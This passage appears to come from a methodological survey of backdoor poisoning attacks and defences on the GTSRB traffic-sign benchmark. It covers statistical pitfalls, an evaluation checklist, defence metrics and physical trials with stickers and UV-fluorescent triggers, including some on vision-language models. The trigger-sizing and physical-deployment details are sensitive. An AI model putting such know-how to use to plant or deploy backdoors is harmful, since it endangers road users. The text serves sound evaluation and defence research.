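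Subtracting the baseline does not catch every false success. The sound classifier in *Poisoned Acoustics* classified 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not the trigger was present. An unpoisoned model might well have had a low baseline rate, so *s* − *b* would have looked like strong evidence of a backdoor. Measuring the poisoned model's error rate on trucks without the trigger exposes the problem. A full check therefore needs four rates, which are the shares of images from outside the target class that the poisoned and unpoisoned networks each assign to the target, with and without the trigger.

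### How many signs are behind the percentage

The result also depends on which signs the camera car happened to pass. If all *N* test images were independent, the 95% interval around a success rate *s* would be

*s* ± 1.96 √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*)

This gives ±0.4 points for a rate of 95% on the 12,180 images that do not show the 100 km/h sign. But those images show only 406 physical signs, with 30 photographs of each, and a trigger that fails on one photograph of a sign is likely to fail on the next.

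To allow for this, score each photograph 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of two photographs of the same sign. Each score has variance *s*(1 − *s*), and each pair from the same sign has covariance *ρs*(1 − *s*). With *m* photographs per sign, the number of successes on one sign has variance

*ms*(1 − *s*) + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρs*(1 − *s*) = *ms*(1 − *s*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

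Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect, *D*. The corrected interval is

*s* ± 1.96 √(*D* × *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*), with *D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

On GTSRB *m* is 30, so *D* is 15.5 if the correlation is 0.5 and 30 if it is 1. In the second case the extra photographs add nothing, and the test is worth exactly as much as one photograph of each sign. The table gives the half-width of the interval, in percentage points, for a success rate of 95%:

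| Triggered images | Photographs | Signs | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes except 100 km/h | 12,180 | 406 | ±0.4 | ±0.8 | ±1.5 | ±2.1 |
| The seven other speed limits | 3,720 | 124 | ±0.7 | ±1.4 | ±2.8 | ±3.8 |
| Stop signs only | 270 | 9 | ±2.6 | ±5.1 | ±10.2 | ±14.2 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula works badly with nine signs. If all photographs of a sign succeed or fail together, a stop-sign test can only produce multiples of one ninth, so a 95% result is impossible. The formula also fails when the success rate is 100%, where it gives an interval of zero width. If the trigger works on every photograph of all nine stop signs, treating each sign as one observation gives a lower 95% limit of 72% (0.05 to the power of 1/9). The same calculation for 406 signs gives 99.3%.

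Nobody seems to have published *ρ* for a backdoor on GTSRB, but ordinary errors do cluster by sign. Stallkamp and colleagues report that a single right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning committee's errors. The committee misread about 68 images in all, including 15 of that sign's 30 photographs. Those 15 were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. If errors were independent and occurred at the committee's average rate, 15 mistakes on one sign would be practically impossible. But the committee classified the sign's other 15 photographs correctly, so the correlation is also well short of 1.

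Even a weak correlation between photographs of the same sign can change a conclusion. Stallkamp and colleagues compared the committee with the best human using a test that treats every photograph as independent, and obtained *p* = 0.014. A design effect of 1.6 would raise that *p*-value above 0.05. With 30 photographs per sign, a design effect that large requires a within-sign correlation of only 0.02 in the differences between the committee's and the human's results.

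### Using training tracks to measure the correlation

An evaluator cannot determine *ρ* directly from the official test set, because the images are shuffled and their filenames contain only a running number. Training filenames also include a track number, according to a file guide from BYU-Idaho. The available test labels show that 270 images are of stop signs, but not which of the nine signs each image shows.

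The GTSRB test images could be grouped by appearance, but this would probably work badly. A distant and a close view of one sign can look quite different, and two separate 50 km/h signs photographed in similar light can look the same. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, uses this method. It computes a 64-bit summary of each picture and groups pictures whose summaries differ from a central one in at most six bits.

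Holding out whole tracks from the training data is easier. A fifth of the tracks in each class gives about 260 signs and 7,800 photographs. The evaluator must set them aside before the data is poisoned, so that neither network trains on any photograph of these signs. A ready-made alternative is the validation set from the competition's first round, which Stallkamp and colleagues still provide with the tracks in order. It consists of whole tracks and is about a third of the present training set.

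After training, the evaluator adds the trigger to the held-out photographs and calculates a success rate *r* for each sign. The standard deviation of these rates, divided by the square root of the number of signs, is a standard error that accounts for the correlation between photographs of the same sign. The design effect *D* is the variance of *r* divided by *s*(1 − *s*)/30. The evaluator can apply *D* to the official test set, which keeps the headline figure comparable with those in other papers. The smallest classes have only seven training tracks each, so the method gives little information about any one of them.

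### When the same sign is on both sides

Held-out data is useful only if it contains signs the network has not seen. The Institut für Neuroinformatik states that each physical sign occurs only once in the dataset, so the official test set meets this condition. Researchers who make their own split risk breaking it. PyTorch, a widely used software library, divides GTSRB only into "train" and "test", so anyone who needs validation data has to split the training images. The obvious way is to pick 20% of them at random.

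*E-Waste-Bench* defines a leakage rate that shows what goes wrong:

*L* = (number of test images with a group mate in training) ÷ (number of test images)

For its own pictures, the rate *L* is 0 when whole groups stay together and 0.75 when the images are split at random. A random 80/20 split of GTSRB, with tracks as the groups, gives a higher rate. A validation image has no photograph of the same sign in training only if the other 29 are all in validation too, which practically never happens, so *L* is effectively 1. The chance that all 30 photographs of a sign land in training is 0.8 to the power of 30, or 0.12%, so all but one or two of the 1,307 training signs would appear in both training and validation.

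Other image collections show how much this can inflate a result. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) trained detectors on pictures of wheat and scored them by mean average precision. With a random split, a detector scored 80.0 on validation images and 61.5 on the real test. When related images stayed together, the scores were 70.0 and 62.5, so the random split added ten points to the validation score while barely changing the test score. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), adding 10–20% leakage to a clean split of driving images raised scores by more than 12%. Adding leakage to a split that already leaked never raised them by more than 5%, so a study's scores can be badly inflated even if adding more duplicates barely changes them.

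On GTSRB the gain in clean accuracy cannot be that large, since testing on signs the network has not seen already gives about 98%. The effect on attack success rate is harder to predict. The network may have trained on the same sign with the trigger and the target label, which should help the attack. It has probably also trained on clean photographs of that sign with the correct label, which could help it resist a weak trigger. No published GTSRB study appears to have measured which effect is larger.

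The problem predates the benchmark. Stallkamp and colleagues criticized two earlier sign-recognition studies, from 2008 and 2010, for leaving it unclear whether photographs of the same sign were in both the training and test sets. The problem also persists in industry. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from different vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random. The practitioners' remedy was to keep all images from a recorded sequence in the same set.

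Published poisoning studies on GTSRB differ in how they split the data. Hapuarachchi and colleagues measured accuracy on a split that did not keep tracks whole, but used the official split for a detector of poisoned images in the same paper. Reif and colleagues report results on the official test set, so split tracks do not affect their success rates. However, they built their validation set by making dozens of altered copies of each photograph and then drawing 20% of the copies at random. Nearly every validation image is therefore a rotated or cropped version of a training image, so the validation score cannot be used to detect overfitting.

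A reader can often tell from the sizes of a split's parts whether it keeps tracks whole. If it does, the number of images in each part is a multiple of 30, or one less for the part that includes the track with the missing image.

### One training run is one observation

The intervals above apply to a single trained network. A second training run may give a different backdoor, because the initial weights, the order of the images and the selection of images to poison all involve chance. Many papers still report a single figure. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks and gives one success rate for each setting, with no measure of spread.

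One of the ten, a patch attack, succeeded 30.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, but 92.2% of the time when only 0.3% were. More poison may really have made the attack weaker, but without a measure of spread, a reader cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance.

Small images make it practical to repeat experiments. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, repeated every experiment five times, for a total of 11,120 poisoned networks and 60 clean ones. The clean networks covered every combination of dataset and design, so each poisoned network had a matching clean one for comparison.

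He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, also used five runs and give standard errors. They compared three ways of choosing which CIFAR-10 images to poison, with the trigger and the poisoning rate fixed. With a blended picture as the trigger and a ResNet18 with no defence, the success rate was 89.7% ± 1.6 for random selection, and 93.1% ± 1.4 and 86.5% ± 0.6 for the other two methods. The choice of images can therefore shift the result by more than six points. However, the 3.4-point gap between random selection and the second method has a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.4²) = 2.1, so five runs are too few to say that the second method is better.

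Hapuarachchi and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 so that others could reproduce their results. This makes one run repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

More runs do not make up for a shortage of signs. If an evaluator averages *R* networks tested on the same images, the variance of the average is roughly

*V*/*R* + *D* × *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*

where *V* is the variance between runs. Only the first term shrinks as *R* grows, because a sign that is difficult for one network is probably difficult for the others. Ten networks tested on 406 signs do not amount to a test on 4,060 signs.

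### Choosing the target and the settings

The choice of target class needs care on GTSRB because the classes vary widely in size and some signs differ by a single digit. Liu and colleagues tried their reflection attack on five target classes, and their headline result came from the one with the highest clean accuracy, 86.30%. Across all five, clean accuracy averaged 84.1% and the attack success rate averaged 90.4%. They give one figure per target and no spread, so some of the variation may come from training rather than the choice of target.

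Sometimes the evaluator does not know the target class in advance. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) covers backdoors that an attacker plants in a general-purpose model before the victim adapts it to a task, with GTSRB among the tasks tested. The class that a trigger leads to depends on the random seed of the victim's training. To identify it, the researchers feed the model an input that contains only the trigger and take the predicted class as the target. They then measure success on images from other classes. This is fair because they choose the target without using the test results. Reporting the highest rate among all 43 classes would be unfair, since even an unpoisoned network misclassifies images into some classes more often than others.

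The same objection applies to every setting that researchers choose by looking at test results, such as trigger strength or when to stop training. Suppose ten settings are equally good and results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The He study's standard error of 1.6 over five runs, for randomly selected images, implies that much variation. With one run per setting, the best of the ten results will on average be about 5.5 points above the true rate. A new run with the same setting would lose that advantage.

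Reif and colleagues listed test accuracy for eight candidate networks and continued with the best, so its 97.14% may be slightly too high. Hapuarachchi and colleagues repaired their poisoned classifier by adding altered images until accuracy on a clean set reached a chosen level, and then reported accuracy on that same set. The accuracy reported after the repair therefore depends partly on the level they chose for stopping.

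Tuning an attack on the test set also gives the attacker too much information. Gu and colleagues specify that the attacker cannot see the customer's validation images. Researchers who choose a trigger by its success on the test set are measuring a stronger attacker than the one they describe.

### A checklist, in order

An evaluator can follow these steps as written. Someone judging a published rate can use them to check what the study left out. The most serious omission is the control (step 5).

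1. Keep the official test set aside. Hold out whole tracks from the training data, and select images to poison only from the remaining tracks.
2. Write down the source classes, the target rule and the definition of success before training. Include at least one small target class and one that is not a speed limit.
3. Choose the trigger strength, the number of poisoned images and the stopping point on the held-out tracks.
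4. Train at least five poisoned networks and five clean ones in the same way. Change the random seed each time, and draw a new set of images to poison.
5. Run both kinds of network on the test images with and without the trigger, leaving out the target class. Report all four rates at which images reach the target.
6. If the poisoned networks send many untouched images to the target, do not attribute the success rate to the trigger. If the baseline rate is high, report how well the trigger works without poisoning as a separate result.
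7. Calculate the design effect from the held-out tracks and use it to widen the interval. For a single source class, give the number of physical signs next to the percentage.
8. Report the average, the lowest and the highest run for every target, including the targets on which the attack did badly.
9. If the test results prompt a change to the attack, go back to step 3 and say so in the report. The official test set is no longer untouched, and GTSRB has no second one.

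## Using the same numbers to judge a defence

A defence should stop the trigger from working without making the classifier less accurate. Researchers usually check this by comparing attack success rate and clean accuracy with and without the defence. These two measures don't suit every kind of defence, and even where they do, a classifier can score well on both and still misread triggered signs.

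### Where a defence acts

A defender can filter the training data, change how the network trains, or inspect or repair a trained network. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a separate review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a trained network, 33% act during training, and fewer than 5% filter the data beforehand.

For a filter, the evaluator should first check which images it removes. Recall is the share of poisoned images the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, measured both on GTSRB for defences that sort the training images and then train a network on the result. Most of their attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, about 3,921 images.

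Against a patch trigger, a defence called DBD identified every poisoned image. But DBD always marks half the dataset as suspect, so it also ignored the labels of about 15,700 genuine images, and its precision was 20%. The paper's own defence, HARVEY, trains a network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible, then uses that network to find the poisoned images. HARVEY also identified them all, and wrongly removed only about 180 genuine ones.

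A backdoor can survive a filter with high recall. A third defence, D-ST, caught 96.1% of the poisoned images when the trigger was a faint cartoon laid over the sign. About 150 poisoned images remained among the roughly 7,800 it marked as clean, and the attack still succeeded 40.86% of the time. Judging a filter therefore also requires testing the finished network.

A defence that acts during training should produce a network with normal clean accuracy and an attack success rate close to the baseline rate. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defence. It adds a small side branch to the network, which learns the trigger quickly because the trigger is simple, and removes the branch after training. The stated aim is to keep the network from assigning triggered images to the target class while preserving its accuracy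 on clean ones. A network could meet that aim and still misclassify every triggered stop sign as something other than the target class.

Repairing a trained network should lower the attack success rate and raise robust accuracy. A detector changes neither because it only inspects the network, so the relevant measures are how many backdoored networks it catches and how many clean ones it passes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports both for GTSRB, and counts a detection only if the detector also identifies the correct target class. Its best detector passed clean networks in 86% of runs and, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, caught a patch backdoor in 78%. Each figure comes from five runs on each of ten networks, so the sample is smaller than the total of 50 runs suggests. Another detector in the comparison wrongly flagged every clean network.

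### When the sign is still misread

A backdoored network might classify a triggered stop sign as a 100 km/h limit and, after a repair, as "no entry". This change lowers the attack success rate but does not raise robust accuracy, because the network still misreads the sign.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) reports all three numbers for defences that clean each image just before the network classifies it. The table below shows its GTSRB results for a ResNet-34 with a 2×2-pixel patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the previous two.

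| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Triggered images in a third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31% | 100.00% | 5.70% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 41.84% | 3.30% | 41.78% | 54.9% |
| DataElixir | 94.38% | 2.49% | 41.73% | 55.8% |
| ZIP | 89.85% | 3.63% | 88.34% | 8.0% |
| SemPurify | 93.44% | 0.39% | 92.77% | 6.8% |
| BDMAE | 97.50% | 0.30% | 97.72% | 2.0% |

DataElixir scores well on the two usual measures, with 94% clean accuracy and a 2.5% attack success rate, but the network still misread more than half of the triggered signs as classes other than the target. DataElixir tries to detect triggered images and uses an image generator to redraw only those it flags. Most clean images pass through unchanged, so clean accuracy is a poor measure of how redrawing affects a sign. ShrinkPad, which transforms every image, has clean accuracy as poor as its robust accuracy.

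The row without a defence has the kind of error described earlier, since 100% and 5.70% add up to more than 100%. The extra 5.70% is exactly the test-set share of a class with 720 images, such as the 30 km/h limit, so this row probably includes the target class. The defended rows apparently leave it out. In another test from the same study, BDMAE failed against a blended cartoon, with an attack success rate of 98.20% and a robust accuracy of 1.77%. If that test had included the target class, the network would have classified nearly all of that class's images correctly, and robust accuracy would have been above 5%. The true robust accuracy without a defence was therefore zero in the patch test, and every defence recovered slightly more accuracy than the table suggests.

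### Two composite scores

Wu and colleagues combine these measurements into two scores for ranking defences. Let *A*, *C* and *R* be attack success rate, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, written as fractions, with subscript 0 for the backdoored network and 1 for the same network after the defence. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

DER = [max(0, *A*₀ − *A*₁) − max(0, *C*₀ − *C*₁) + 1] ÷ 2

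The robust improvement rate (RIR) replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, *R*₁ − *R*₀) − max(0, *C*₀ − *C*₁) + 1] ÷ 2

Both scores run from 0 to 1. For two of the defences in the table, the published figures give:

- DataElixir: DER = (0.9751 − 0.0393 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.968, and RIR = (0.3603 − 0.0393 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.661
- SemPurify: DER = (0.9961 − 0.0487 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.974, and RIR = (0.8707 − 0.0487 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.911

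The two defences have almost the same DER, although SemPurify restored the right label to more than twice as many triggered signs as the other did. Their RIRs are clearly different. Each RIR would be about 0.03 higher with the correct starting value of zero for robust accuracy.

Neither score gives much weight to lost clean accuracy. BDMAE's DER of 0.994 is only 0.02 higher than SemPurify's, although SemPurify lowered clean accuracy by 4.87 points (about 615 of the 12,630 test images) and BDMAE by 0.81 points (about 102 images).

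The results of Zhao and Wressnegger show the same thing for defences that act during training. They do not report robust accuracy, so only DER can be calculated. These are their figures for a ResNet18 on GTSRB with a patch trigger:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | DER | Extra clean test images misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.01% | 100.00% | – | – |
| HARVEY | 96.90% | 0.00% | 0.994 | 140 |
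| ABL | 95.99% | 0.02% | 0.990 | 255 |
| D-ST | 95.83% | 0.00% | 0.989 | 275 |
| CBD | 95.59% | 0.14% | 0.987 | 306 |
| DBD | 92.68% | 0.29% | 0.972 | 673 |

All five scores would round to 0.97 or more, even though the best and the worst differ by 533 clean test images. The 673 images that DBD lost are about as many as all the photographs of 22 physical signs.

The scores are so close together because of how the formula works. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and stopping a perfect attack adds another 0.5, while each percentage point of clean accuracy lost lowers the score by only 0.005. When CBD faced a different trigger in the same study, clean accuracy fell from 97.06% to 54.20%, so the network misread about 5,400 more ordinary test images, but its DER was still 0.758. A defence that left the network labelling every sign as a 50 km/h limit would score about 0.54 if the attack's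 target were some other class, which is higher than the 0.5 for doing nothing.

DER scores for different attacks are not directly comparable either. The warp trigger that Xu, Li and colleagues tested on GTSRB succeeded 67.66% of the time, so even a perfect defence against it could not have a DER above 0.84. DER also measures the loss of clean accuracy relative to the backdoored network, whose accuracy the poisoning may already have lowered. Their camera patch lowered clean accuracy by about five points, and a defence that recovered none of that loss would not have its DER reduced.

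DER and RIR are useful for sorting a long list of results. To choose between defences, a reader needs the separate numbers.

### One protocol for many attacks

How two defences rank can depend on the attack as much as on the score. ABL's attack success rate on GTSRB with the ResNet18 averaged 34.83% over six attacks, but three of the results were below 0.1%, one was 11.32%, and two were above 97%. BDMAE did best against the patch but hardly affected the blended cartoon.

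*BackdoorBench* runs many combinations in the same way to make such differences visible. It pairs each of 12 attacks with each of 16 defences, which gives 192 pairs per setting. The settings cover four datasets (including GTSRB), four network designs and five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%). Wu and colleagues report 11,492 of the 15,360 possible evaluations. Some of the others are probably missing because several defences need a type of layer that not every network has.

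Most defences scored well against the basic patch attack on all four datasets, but most had a low DER against the blended trigger, which is almost as old. The patch attack alone is therefore an easy test of a defence.

The range of poisoning rates tested also matters, because a higher rate can make the defender's work easier. ABL first isolates the training images that the network learns fastest, on the assumption that they are poisoned. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 images that ABL isolated were clean at a poisoning rate of 5%, and all 500 were poisoned at 10%. ABL would therefore look useless in a study that tested only the lower rate and effective in one that tested only the higher rate.

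A defence's settings also affect its results. Wu and colleagues found that defences that remove parts of the network are very sensitive to how much they remove. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of ABL's main setting for each attack and reported the best result. This was generous to a rival method, but a real defender could not do the same, because finding the value with the lowest attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

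### What defence papers leave out

Few studies are this thorough. Abad and colleagues covered papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two older defences that other papers often use for comparison. They recorded which metrics each paper reported:

| Metric | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | about 65% | about 80% |
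| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |

Some of the gaps are legitimate, since a detector that only inspects a network does not change its accuracy. But a repair reported with an attack success rate and no clean accuracy cannot be judged. In their own experiments on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that the defences that left one difficult clean-label attack with the lowest success rates had also reduced clean accuracy to single digits, so a table of success rates alone would have ranked those defences first.

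Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, whether in the image or inside the network. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%, and results at those rates may not hold at lower ones. The detector UNICORN had a published detection rate of 95% for a patch attack with 5% poisoning. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested it on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poisoning and reported a detection rate of only 54%.

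Abad and colleagues also recommend applying each defence to a network with no backdoor and reporting its clean accuracy. Most papers do not discuss this. A defender rarely knows whether a network is poisoned, so many of the networks a defence is applied to will have no backdoor. Yu and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.99% for an unpoisoned GTSRB network, but they do not report its accuracy with any of the defences applied.

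Per-class accuracy is just as important for defences that discard training data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* describes a 2026 defence that trains only on images the network stays uncertain about for many rounds. It deliberately does not balance the selection across classes, because balancing could bring back poisoned images from the target class. On GTSRB, an unbalanced selection could leave very few images of the rarest signs, and accuracy on those signs could then fall with little effect on the overall average.

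### What a low success rate can prove

Even when a defence brings the attack success rate down to the baseline rate, the result applies only to the trigger tested. A low rate for one yellow square does not rule out a backdoor that responds to a different mark. Researchers who planted the backdoor know which trigger to test, but a customer who receives a network from someone else does not. The trigger's strength also matters, because a stronger version may succeed where a faint one fails, as happened with the stripes that Barni and colleagues used.

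In experiments that included GTSRB, Riaz and Yu (*Low-ASR Backdoors*, 2026) found that a low measured attack success rate does not prove a model is free of a backdoor.

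## Testing with real signs and cameras

In nearly all the GTSRB results so far, researchers added the trigger digitally to existing photographs. A real attacker has to put the trigger on the sign itself and rely on a car's camera to capture it. Researchers who have tested this on real signs often report success rates above 90%, but mostly from a few metres away.

### What a digital test skips

Because GTSRB images are already cropped, a digital test skips the detector and the camera, which adjusts brightness and colour. Many evaluators also add the trigger after resizing, so the classifier receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose.

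Some triggers can exist only in a digital image. Reif sorted published triggers by whether they could appear in an unedited photograph. A patch could if a physical object looked enough like it, and a reflection could with some difficulty, but blended pictures, warps, sinusoidal stripes and sample-specific patterns could not. Reif did not test this classification, but it seems right for triggers that depend on exact pixel values. The 100% success rate that Xu, Li and colleagues measured for a sample-specific pattern therefore applies only to an attacker who can edit the image between the camera and the classifier.

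A sign's colours also change when it is photographed. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an evasion attack that places a light display in front of real signs. The paper's digital simulation did not match the photographs well, largely because the red of the real stop sign varied with reflections and with the camera's white balance (its automatic colour correction). A yellow sticker would vary in the same way, while a digital patch is the same yellow in every test image.

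The trigger's position in the image depends on the detector. If the detector's box is off by a tenth of the sign's width, a 3×3 patch in a 32×32 image moves by nearly three pixels, almost its whole width.

Rotation avoids some of these problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that a sign's tilt stays roughly the same as a car approaches, while its size in the image keeps changing. They report that their attack also worked on a physically rotated stop sign. But their digital test images are not quite equivalent to photos of a rotated sign, because the software rotated the background too.

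### The real size of a 3×3-pixel patch

To find the physical size of a digital patch, an evaluator needs to know how much of the image the sign fills. If a sign *W* millimetres wide fills *n* pixels of the network's input, a patch *p* pixels wide represents a square with sides of

*p* × *W* ÷ *n* millimetres

Reif and colleagues added 10% to each side of the detector's box, so a sign filled 83% of the crop's width (1 ÷ 1.2), or about 27 of 32 pixels. GTSRB images have about the same margin. On a sign 600 mm wide, a 3×3-pixel patch therefore corresponds to a 67 mm square (3 × 600 ÷ 27), slightly smaller than a standard Post-it note (76 mm).

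Signs come in several sizes, and crops can be tighter or looser than this:

| Width of the sign | Sign fills all 32 pixels | Sign fills 27 pixels | Sign fills 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 mm | 39 mm | 47 mm | 63 mm |
| 600 mm | 56 mm | 67 mm | 90 mm |
| 750 mm | 70 mm | 83 mm | 113 mm |
| 900 mm | 84 mm | 100 mm | 135 mm |

The same "3×3 patch" could thus be a 39 mm sticker or a 135 mm one. GTSRB's annotation files give the corners of the box around each sign, so an evaluator can measure *n* for every image but has to assume the sign's physical width, which the files don't include.

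The camera's resolution limits how much of the patch's detail the photograph captures. A sign *d* metres away spans about *F* × *W* ÷ *d* pixels in the photograph, where *W* is now in metres and *F* is the focal length of the lens in pixels. The table uses a 600 mm sign and a hypothetical camera with *F* = 1,000. The first and last rows correspond to the narrowest and widest signs in GTSRB.

| Distance | Width of the sign in the photograph | Width of a 67 mm square on it |
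|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| 20 m | 30 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| 10 m | 60 pixels | 6.7 pixels |
| 5 m | 120 pixels | 13.3 pixels |
| 2.7 m | 222 pixels | 24.7 pixels |

At 40 m the square is less than two pixels wide, so it can completely cover at most one camera pixel, and the pixels around its edge mix its colour with the sign's. Enlarging the crop to 32×32 cannot restore the lost detail. A digital test that adds the patch after resizing would give the classifier the same sharp 3×3 square in all five cases, so the digital rate is least realistic for the smallest signs.

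Miniature signs need a similar conversion. *The Outline of Deception* tested its evasion attack on signs printed on A4 paper, which is 210 mm wide. A sign that wide looks the same size as a 600 mm sign 2.9 times as far away, so a photograph taken from 0.5 m is equivalent to one of a 600 mm road sign taken from about 1.4 m.

### Trials with stickers

In the first physical test of a traffic-sign backdoor, Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their poisoned network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. That percentage is the network's score for a single image and doesn't measure how often the attack would work. By the calculation used earlier for nine stop signs, one success in one trial gives a lower 95% limit of only 5% on the success rate. The test shows that the attack can work on a real sign, but the 90.3%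 success rate for the yellow square comes from digitally altered images.

Reif and colleagues tested stickers with a complete pipeline, in which a YOLOv8 detector found each sign and a poisoned classifier identified it. They had trained the classifier to associate yellow patches of varying shape, shade, size and position with the 100 km/h limit. It recognised signs with no sticker or with a pink or green one, but classified signs with a yellow sticker as 100 km/h limits.

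The pink and green stickers served as a control, showing that covering part of the sign was not enough to cause the error. The other control would be to test an unpoisoned network on a sign with a yellow sticker, although the low rate of this error in the digital version of that test suggests that the yellow colour alone doesn't explain the result.

Reif and colleagues say the sticker worked reliably in varying light and from different angles and distances. They do not give the number of signs or photographs, the distances or a success rate, so readers cannot compare the result with the digital success rate of 99.03%. They also found the clean-label backdoor harder to reproduce with a real object, which had to match fairly closely the shade of green and the position that the trigger always had in training.

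### Trials with fluorescent ink

Two later studies used ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light makes it glow. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, attacked sign classifiers. On digital GTSRB images their attack succeeded 97.08% of the time, averaged over four network designs. For the physical test they put a sign on a tripod on a closed road and photographed it from four distances and five angles, by day and by night. These are the averages over the five angles:

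| Distance | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 95% | 99% |
| 3 m | No result | 92% |
| 4 m | No result | 80% |

Every rate in the original grid is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten photographs for each combination. At 4 m by night, the rate ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the angle.

The missing results matter more than the differences between the reported ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues mark half of the daytime grid as "N/A" and explain that in bright surroundings the lamp becomes too weak to activate the ink as the distance grows. If the missing combinations count as failures, the daytime average falls from 95% to 47.5%. The angles were also mild, since a flat sign seen from 25° to one side looks only 9% narrower.

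Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, tested two detectors and two early vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. The attack had three versions. The model was supposed to overlook a sign, to report a stop sign where there was only a blank panel, or to mistake another sign for a stop sign. The researchers took 104 photographs of signs 60 cm wide with a phone camera, at a distance of 5 m and a light level of 1,000 lux. These are the success rates for the models trained on GTSRB:

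| Model | Sign overlooked | Blank panel read as "stop" | Other sign read as "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 99.04% | 97.12% | 100% |
| YOLOv11 (detector) | 98.08% | 96.15% | 96.15% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (vision-language) | 100% | 95.19% | 100% |
| MiniGPT-4 (vision-language) | 97.12% | 94.23% | 96.15% |

The lowest of these rates is 98 successes out of 104. Yuan and colleagues do not say how many different signs they photographed, so the uncertainty could be much larger than for 104 independent trials. They compared poisoned and unpoisoned models on ordinary signs but give no success rate for the glowing trigger on an unpoisoned model. That control would be especially useful because the trigger was a red heart, and a vision-language model might associate red with stopping even without a backdoor.

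They also varied the conditions for the third version of the attack:

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 97.12% |
| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96.15% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.31% | 95.19% | 91.35% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.46% | 90.38% | 83.65% |
| "Cloudy" | 100% | 100% | 96.15% |
| "Sunny" | 95.19% | 96.15% | 94.23% |

The "sunny" rates are all between those for 1,000 and 2,000 lux. But *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes outdoor tests of an evasion attack, gives about 18,000 lux for sunny weather and 7,000 for cloudy. In the "sunny" test, the sign was probably in shade or the sun was weak. Weather descriptions are much less informative than light levels in lux. Since success was already falling at 3,000 lux, these results do not show that the attack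 would work in full sunlight.

Success also fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 m from the sign. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the sign's small size in the image. They acknowledge that they tested recognition models rather than a whole vehicle.

| Study | System tested | Photographs | Distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Detector and classifier in one network | 1 | Not given | 1 of 1 |
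| Reif and colleagues | Detector followed by classifier | Not given | "Varying" | Not given |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues | Classifier | Apparently 10 per combination | 1–4 m | 50–100%, with half the daytime results missing |
| Yuan and colleagues | Detectors and vision-language models | 104 | 5 m in the main test | 94–100% |

None of the four measured the gap between digital and physical success on the same signs. Other researchers have started to collect the photographs needed for this comparison. *LaserGuider* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by laser light on a sign and includes a dataset of photographs of real signs with this trigger.

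### Angle and distance in other tasks

Studies of other driving tasks have varied the camera position more widely. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a detector of everyday objects, so their rates do not apply to sign classification. They recorded 100 consecutive frames at each of five angles (15° to 165°, where 90° is head-on) and five distances (1 m to 5 m). The table compares a flat chessboard pattern with a real basketball, which triggered a separate backdoor trained on more varied images.

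| Trigger | What varied | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Angle | 16.62% | 67.45% | 93.08% | 65.59% | 15.40% | 51.63% |
| Basketball | Angle | 58.45% | 84.96% | 91.53% | 86.32% | 60.03% | 76.26% |
| Chessboard | Distance | 54.09% | 82.79% | 31.72% | 4.86% | 0.00% | 34.69% |
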